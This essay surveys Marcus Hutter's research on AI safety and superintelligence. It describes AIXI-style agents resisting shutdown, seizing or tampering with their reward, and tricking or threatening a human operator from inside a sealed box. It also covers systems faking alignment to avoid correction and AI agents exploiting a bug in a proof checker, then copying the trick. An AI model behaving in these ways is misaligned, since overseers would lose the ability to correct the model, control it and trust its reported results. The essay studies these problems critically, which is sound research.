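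Hutter's conjecture looks right for AIXI, provided that its lifetime is long and that gathering resources makes it safer. AIXI plans for the highest lifetime total of reward. Suppose it has secured the maximum reward of 1 per step, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that someone switches it off. It can expect about 100 more steps of reward. If it cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent, it can expect about 1,000. The second guess requires an agent that would edit itself until it no longer cared about its future. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a button forgot to eat and sleep, but rats do not plan for the highest lifetime total, so they are a poor guide to what AIXI would do.

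### Agents that keep their goals

Whether an agent would make such an edit depends on how it judges its future selves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command that replaces its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, with one that always returns 1.

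Suppose the agent expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it leaves itself alone, and 5 if it makes the change, because afterwards it would stop trying. If it scores the future with the new function, the change is worth 100, so the agent types the command. If it overlooks the effect on its own behaviour, both options look like 60 wins and it may make the change by accident. If it foresees the effect and scores the future with its current function, it compares 60 with 5 and leaves itself alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that agents of this last kind have no reason to make harmful changes, even if they can make any change at any time. Their proof requires that the agent's beliefs about what it will observe do not depend on the changes it makes to itself.

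This protects the goal, but the goal may still be a bad one. An agent whose goal is to maximise a reward signal can keep that goal and still tamper with the signal. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish changes to the reward function from changes to the information it receives. In their example, an agent gets one point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. It could rewrite the reward function so that rocks earn points too, or feed the function false information about what is in the goal area.

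The paper represents each situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions through that thing to its reward. Designers can remove the incentive by removing the chain, for instance by having the agent judge its plans with its current reward function. The method can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. The paper also describes design principles that together remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering, however capable the agent becomes.

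Goal preservation is also a problem if the designers made a mistake in the goal, because an agent that defends its current goal has a reason to stop them from correcting it. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such a correction as tampering too. So having "no incentive to change its own goals", as Hutter put it in Sydney, is only part of what a safe agent needs.

### Pessimism and a mentor

Exploration is a separate danger, since an agent that tries things to see what happens may fall into a trap it cannot leave. Hutter's remedy comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which he called the first paper on superintelligence safety at the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue for machine learning theory. The paper describes an agent that keeps its most probable hypotheses, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds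 a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those hypotheses.

For example, a road is worth 0.6 for certain, while a shortcut across a frozen lake is worth 0.9 if the ice holds and 0 if it breaks. The agent is 96 per cent sure that the ice will hold. An ordinary agent values the shortcut at 0.864 and takes it. A pessimistic agent with $\beta$ = 0.95 also takes it, because the probability that the ice will hold already exceeds 0.95. With $\beta$ = 0.98, the agent must also consider that the ice may break, so it takes the road.

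An agent like this would learn little by itself, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its current beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate for itself by a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

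The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event, and imagine a world exactly like the real one until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero for ever. Until then, no evidence can count against this imaginary world in favour of the real one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore always takes it into account, and sees a worst case of zero in any action that would cause the event. If $w$ is the initial weight of the real world and the imaginary one weighs $c$ times as much, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time without the mentor is at least

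$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

With $w$ = 0.1 and $c$ = 1/1,000, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.999999. For a world as complicated as ours, $w$ would start out far smaller. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising $w$ by letting the mentor act for a long time first.

The approach is attractive because nobody has to define a catastrophe in advance. But the theorem assumes that the real world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses, that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that checking for the event takes limited computation. The approach does not protect against harms that have already happened once, and it discourages unprecedented benefits as much as unprecedented disasters. The agent also requires far too much computation to run in its general form.

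### A room with one door

Hutter's next proposal removes the agent's incentive to seek power. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), the agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. They exchange text, and the operator enters rewards. The agent maximizes reward only within the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, with zero reward for any remaining steps. Its rewards are therefore settled before anything it has said can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would not increase them.

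Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their argument. The rewards are stored in the computer's memory, and the agent might come to believe that the stored number is what counts. It might then trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the number. This belief fits the evidence as well as the intended one does, as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

Their solution is to penalise hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that a hypothesis that tracks the outside world while the door is shut needs more memory than one that tracks only the room. If so, a strong enough penalty can bring the probability that the agent eventually settles for good on harmless hypotheses as close to 1 as desired. The evidence for this assumption is modest. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks,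 memory use rose with the size of the environment. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the real world is among the hypotheses.

The theorem's main weakness is that it holds only "eventually", so it doesn't cover the period before the agent has learned that the outside world is irrelevant. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its reward, before it knows enough to make elaborate plans, but they call this argument hand-waving.

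The operator is also inside the room. The agent gains by convincing the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. It could also threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could only carry out a threat through the operator, who can leave and do nothing. This reply holds if the operator recognises the threat, but it is less reassuring if the operator leaves with a plausible plan without knowing that it is harmful.

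### An agent that prefers to stop

The last proposal gives an agent an incentive to shut itself down once it becomes too powerful. It relies on the fact that AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it uses to make predictions stop producing output. If it gives sun a probability of 0.6 and rain 0.3, 0.1 is missing. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no more actions. They prove that AIXI treats death exactly like entering a state in which every later reward is zero.

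If an agent expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.8 each, living is worth 8 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of living to −2 but leaves death at 0, so the agent prefers to die. In most reinforcement learning, the subtraction would not change the agent's preference, since all the options would fall by the same amount. According to the theorems, an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if all rewards are positive, and choose it whenever it can if all rewards are negative.

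Hutter's idea is that a weak agent with negative rewards doesn't know how to end its existence, so it tries to keep its rewards as close to zero as possible. Once it is intelligent enough to find a way to end its existence, it does so. A tripwire that shuts the agent down under a stated condition is an alternative, but someone has to specify, check and enforce that condition, and a superintelligence might find a way around it. A self-terminating agent has no such barrier to evade, because its own goal is to stop.

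However, there is no reason to expect an agent to become able to stop itself at the same level of intelligence at which it becomes able to do harm. The agent will stop before it has been of any use if the off switch is easy to reach, and may have to become dangerous to reach one that is hard to get to. *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter's ASI Safety via suicide?*, a forum post by someone who had read the slides but not watched the full video, raises a related objection. An agent that wants to stop may realise that people built it to work and will keep it running, and overpower them first. The same reasoning leads AIXI to seize the keyboard. If an agent's owners restore it from a backup every time it stops, it can end its negative rewards only by stopping the owners.

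Two further objections in the post are that a safe agent doesn't prevent a competitor from building a dangerous one, and that it may not be possible to make a system with such explicit reward ranges competitive. Martin and colleagues call their own proposal tentative. They say that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that designing a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself is a major problem.

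Another difficulty is that AIXI has to learn its environment but cannot learn from its own death. If it starts with equal belief in a safe world and one with a 10 per cent risk of death per step, surviving 20 steps lowers its belief in the risky world to about 11 per cent, even if that world is the real one. An agent with positive rewards therefore grows overconfident. An agent with negative rewards that repeatedly tries and fails to die may conclude that it can't.

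The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Hutter's concern for the agent's own welfare. If the agent were conscious and its rewards reflected how it felt, its designers would have given it a life it would prefer to end. But the sign of a reward may have nothing to do with feelings, and in most other agents it is only a convention. The theory does not settle which view is right.

### An agent outside its world

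AIXI can represent its own death, but it does not model itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running them. A real machine runs on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything else, and people or the machine itself can alter that hardware. Several of the remedies above assume that the agent's computations are safe from such interference.

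The obvious fix is an agent that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Researchers usually assumed this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove it. They considered one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns this rule. But an imagined adversary chooses these sequences, and the agent itself might never produce them. After a standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the predictor does learn every deterministic environment. The usual assumption is therefore partly right, but whether the agent would behave well in practice remains open.

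Wyeth and Hutter prefer to give the agent a reflective oracle, as in the games with several players, so that its hypotheses can include worlds containing agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this approach to Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own future behaviour. These agents still have unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agents would treat improvements to themselves.

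### Do trained systems pursue reward?

All of Hutter's remedies assume that the agent pursues the goal its designers wrote down. But engineers adjust a neural network until its behavior earns reward, rather than writing a goal into it, so it may end up pursuing something else that happened to go along with reward in training. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their work on reward tampering dealt only with the training objective, not with the goals a trained system might develop.

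Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on embeddedness, defended the AIXI approach in 2026, while warning that his career gives him a reason to favour it. He argues that it assumes about the right level of access to a system. People can read a large pretrained network's predicted probabilities but understand little of what goes on inside it, and developers then train it further with rewards. AIXI likewise combines a predictor that nobody can fully interpret with an explicit reward. Theorists can therefore work out which properties would make such a system safe, and engineers can look for ways to produce them. For example, training only on short-term feedback might approximate the agent in the sealed room, and detecting unfamiliar situations might approximate pessimism.

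Wyeth also doubts that a very capable system would stop pursuing reward. Developers reward it for success on a huge range of tasks, through many changes of circumstance. If it generalised so badly that its goal changed when a new year began, he asks, why wouldn't its abilities break down too?

That is a good argument against arbitrary changes of goal. It is weaker against a system that has a different goal and earns reward in training only to avoid correction, since it would behave just like a system whose goal is reward. Wyeth lists this possibility and says he remains confused about parts of the problem. He also concedes that reinforcement learning produces behaviour without revealing a plan that people could inspect, and that results about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all. He therefore expects the theory to help more with controlling a superintelligence than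 with giving it the right values.

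## Intelligence explosion, the limits of intelligence and timelines

How soon anyone will need to control a superintelligence depends partly on how fast machines could get from human-level intelligence to far beyond it. Hutter (2012) addresses this question in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a paper that responds to the philosopher David Chalmers and was the basis for Hutter's talk at that year's Singularity Summit Australia.

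In 2010 Chalmers argued, without defining intelligence, that an intelligence explosion should be taken seriously. He reasoned that something like intelligence exists and that many mental abilities correlate with it. Those abilities might explode, so intelligence might too. Hutter agrees with most of this, but objects that it leaves unclear what a society of such minds would be like, or what exactly would be exploding. The step from abilities to intelligence is also weaker than it looks. People who are good at arithmetic tend to be intelligent, but computers became millions of times faster at arithmetic without a matching gain in intelligence. Chalmers himself listed a failure of this correlation as a possible obstacle to an explosion.

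The argument for a singularity that Hutter finds most compelling goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of research. Once programs as capable as human researchers do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After ten of them, computers are 1,024 times faster and 34 hours of the four years remain.

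Hutter expects physics to prevent a literal infinity, but he thinks turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would be close enough. The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took 50 per cent more work than the last, the four years would become eight. If each took twice as much work as the last, every doubling would take two years and there would be no explosion.

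### Faster thinking and better thinking

The series describes growing speed, which Hutter says is not the same as intelligence. He points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey he co-wrote, includes a similar argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

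Hutter separates the speed of an agent from the speed of its environment. If only the environment speeds up, the agent has more information for each decision but less time to think. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, though there is probably a limit to how much it can get out of each one. If both speed up equally, everything happens faster but nothing else changes.

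If a simulated city and its simulated surroundings ran 1,000 times faster, a proof that takes the city's researchers 20 years to find would arrive after 7.3 days of outside time. The researchers would have the same information and the same time to think as before, so they would make the same decisions. If they would have failed at normal speed, they would still fail, but within about a week. Their clocks would speed up with them, so no measurement within the city could reveal the change. They could notice it only by looking at the outside world, where a three-second remark would seem to last 50 minutes and a day-long laboratory test would take 1,000 days of their time.

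The researchers' scores on the universal intelligence measure also stay the same, because the measure depends on what an agent does in each cycle, not how long the cycle lasts. But if only the researchers sped up, each would have almost 17 minutes to think about every second of events, and their decisions might well improve. A chess program given more time searches further ahead and usually plays better. Hutter accepts that many algorithms work like this and concludes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

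### Inside and outside observers

Hutter found an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated society with fixed computing power, even if its algorithms improve. If the society gains computing power and uses it to speed everything up, its members notice no more than the researchers in the city do. If it uses the extra power to add members, none of them becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might. Hutter was cautious about this last possibility. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't obvious that adding members would keep increasing intelligence without limit, and he saw no clear sign that involving more people leads to better decisions.

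Outside observers would at first see machines building better machines. They could record events in the simulation and play them back slowly, but if it ran at 1,000 times normal speed, each day would produce 1,000 days of material. Eventually they could follow only rough statistics. Hutter adds that a society with good reasons to compress its information would look more and more like random noise, because perfectly compressed data has no visible pattern. Connecting a brain to a computer would help only for a while, since the artificial part would keep growing until the biological part no longer mattered.

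The danger to outsiders depends on the direction of growth. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever more efficient computers, and outsiders can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter, so outsiders have to compete with superior minds for resources and eventually cannot escape.

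Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone recognizing it. This is plausible for the inhabitants of the simulated society but less so for outsiders, who can judge results without understanding the reasoning behind them. For example, a spectator who cannot follow a chess program's calculations can still see that it wins. Outsiders would lose this evidence only if the society stopped producing anything they could use or check.

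### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

Hutter's theory seems to rule out an intelligence explosion, because AIXI has the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure. He illustrates this maximum with games. In a world with only noughts and crosses, an agent could learn to play perfectly, and nothing could then be more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take so much computation that programs can keep improving without reaching it.

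Whether improvement towards a maximum counts as an explosion depends on the scale. Suppose a chess program's intelligence $I$ rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1. On the scale $1/(1-I)$, a score of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000, so the same progress grows without limit. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but notes that a tiny advantage can decide everything when the winner takes all. The theory also gives no figure for how far below AIXI humans are. Hutter doubts that they are near the top, but cannot rule it out.

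One objection to the bound is that AIXI has the highest average score over all computable worlds but not the highest score in each one. In a world containing a safe with a four-digit code, an agent built with the code opens the safe at once, while AIXI needs about 5,000 attempts on average if it starts out giving every code the same weight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by 14 researchers including Hutter and Legg, responds that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same data as its rival. This answers the objection in the safe example, because AIXI would then know the code too.

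AIXI is an upper bound on one particular average score across all computable worlds, so it is a poor guide to how capable a machine could become in the real world. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this average is the wrong measure for AI that has to be useful in our world. They also accept that the choice of universal computer, on which the scores depend, may matter in practice. Physics sets firmer limits, such as the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, and the time that experiments take.

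Hutter expects competition to push a simulated society towards AIXI anyway. Agents that seek computing power will obtain more of it and spread, and better decisions will help them do so. In the end each would act as much like AIXI as its share of the hardware allowed, and mathematicians could study the society by studying AIXI. (He sets aside worlds with a single mind or a tightly controlled population, where this pressure would be absent.)

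In 2012 Hutter tentatively predicted that such agents would probably improve themselves and manipulate or threaten their teachers to get more reward. He thought they would probably not tamper with their own reward systems, because that would lead to an early death and so to little reward overall. He later took the opposite view, that AIXI would seize control of its reward and that a wireheading superintelligence would protect itself.

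### Diversity and the value of copied lives

Hutter expects some changes long before any singularity, because software is easy to copy and modify. If minds are software, people could produce many variants of them, run them at different speeds and design them for particular jobs. Simulated life would become far more diverse than human life.

He also expects an individual life to lose value. He argues that people value life partly because replacing a person takes so much time and effort. He compares this loss of value with how machines lowered the value of physical labour and printing lowered the value of expert knowledge. Governments would stop paying his salary once a digital copy of him could do the same research almost for free. Someone with a backup from yesterday might take up a deadly sport, since they would lose at most a day. Hutter suggests that it may then be ethically acceptable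 to freeze, alter or even kill AIs that are abundant or have backups, and that laws against experimenting on them may never emerge.

This is a reasonable prediction about behaviour, but the ethical conclusion does not follow. How hard someone is to replace does not measure the harm done to them. A backup may limit what a mind loses when it is deleted, but it does not reduce the pain the mind feels during an experiment. The existence of many other minds also does not make up for the loss of one that has no backup. Hutter's own views make the problem worse, because he writes in the same paper that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. He was giving this side of the question more weight by the time of the Sydney keynote.

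### From AGI to ASI

Fourteen years after the talk, Hutter and his co-authors returned to the transition from human-level machines to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at about the level of a median human on most mental tasks. An ASI must be superhuman at virtually everything people do. It must also reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because they could otherwise match any ASI by building one and asking it for the answer.

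If the simulated city had 20,000 experts running 1,000 times faster, they would do ten years' work in 3.65 days and more than 80 years' work in a month. On problems that require only thought, the city would probably pass the test, even though nobody in it had become more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues similarly find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running many times faster, would amount to ASI. Speed therefore counts towards superintelligence in 2026, although Hutter had separated it from intelligence in 2012. The two positions are compatible because the earlier one concerns what intelligence is, while the later one concerns what a whole system can achieve.

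The report describes four pathways from AGI to ASI, which may operate together. The first is more computing power, larger models and more data. The authors estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these would increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold, or ten billion-fold over a decade. Even without growth in spending, they expect a computation that costs a billion dollars today to cost just under 1,000 dollars in ten years.

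A second pathway is a change of method, such as a new kind of architecture, which is almost impossible to predict. A third is the coordination of many AGIs in companies or markets. The joint report expresses more confidence in this pathway than Hutter did in 2012. It states that large enough groups of human-level systems would likely be superhuman, at least in the quantity of work they could do.

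The last pathway is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. It could do this through better code and hardware designs, through useful data that one generation of systems leaves to the next, or through specialisation that frees resources for further growth. Hutter's default scenario in 2012 included hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's series. The 2026 paper considers this possible but calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because real systems usually meet limits and level off.

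They identify seven bottlenecks and treat the importance of each as an open question.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data runs short | Simulations and self-generated data |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient systems |
| Neural networks | The present approach cannot reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
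| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning by interaction, large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test general superhuman ability quickly enough | Tests built by AI, AI help for human reviewers |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

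Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that the regular doubling of computing power now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Over roughly 20 doublings, that means each doubling takes about 16 per cent more effort than the last, which would lengthen Solomonoff's series from four years to just under five. On these figures, harder research alone would not prevent an explosion. Factories and physical experiments are a more serious obstacle because faster thinking does not speed them up as much, and the researchers in the city would spend years of their own time waiting for results.

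The abstraction problem is like the problem of the fast-thinking dog. Alexander Lerchner, one of the co-authors, suggests that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to go beyond them however fast they run. According to the report, a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. This remains a thought experiment, and existing concepts can take a system a long way, since AI has already constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time.

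Outsiders can evaluate results they could not have produced, but only if the check is sound. The report describes a 2026 case study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no means of stopping the agents that cheated.

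### Timelines and policy

In February 2012, Hutter wrote that "this century may witness a technological explosion of a degree deserving the name singularity," and described his predictions as speculative. He also mentioned the belief that within 20 to 30 years a single computer would have the raw power of a human brain, with software not far behind, but he presented it as the reason for optimism about AGI at the time, not as his own forecast. His press page lists interviews from 2012 and 2017 and panel discussions from 2012, 2013 and 2017, and his lecture page lists the 2013 talk "Soft Aspects of Hard Intelligence", but neither page records a forecast from any of them.

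In the 2026 report, Genewein and 13 colleagues jointly write that the possibility of passing AGI and reaching ASI "within the next decade or two cannot easily be dismissed". They give no probability, so the statement does not show whether Hutter now expects ASI sooner than he did in 2012. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to level off before AGI, or to continue fairly smoothly to a weak form of ASI, than to stop at human level.

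Hutter wrote in 2012 that preventing AGI research would be very difficult but not impossible, and that preventing faster computers would be even harder. He pointed to the slow progress of climate negotiations, and thought a singularity might already be unavoidable. He considered unwillingness to go ahead the most likely obstacle to one, but still not very likely. The 2026 report similarly describes a deliberate slowdown as plausible and coordinated global regulation as perhaps unrealistic. It assumes that researchers will solve AI safety well enough, but warns that this is far from certain.

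Hutter's 2026 book, *Job-Less Utopia: Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI*, starts from the premise that AGI and robots will "eventually" make production independent of human labour. The passages quoted in a critical review, *Review: Job-Less Utopia*, give no date. Hutter proposes taxing the increased output and paying everyone a basic income. According to the publisher's description in the forum thread *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter*, the income would come in three phases, under laws passed in advance and triggered by the level of automation. He also proposes a tax on socially wasteful jobs, and argues that democracies will correct themselves as displaced workers become a majority and vote for redistribution.

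The reviewer accepts most of the economics but not the politics. Workers gained influence partly because they could strike, and Hutter concedes that full automation would remove that leverage. He suggests that the threat of revolt could still restrain a government, but admits that autonomous weapons would weaken that threat too. The reviewer therefore asks why people the state no longer needs would keep any political power. Hutter relies on elections in his reply, which assumes that those in power would still have to accept the results.
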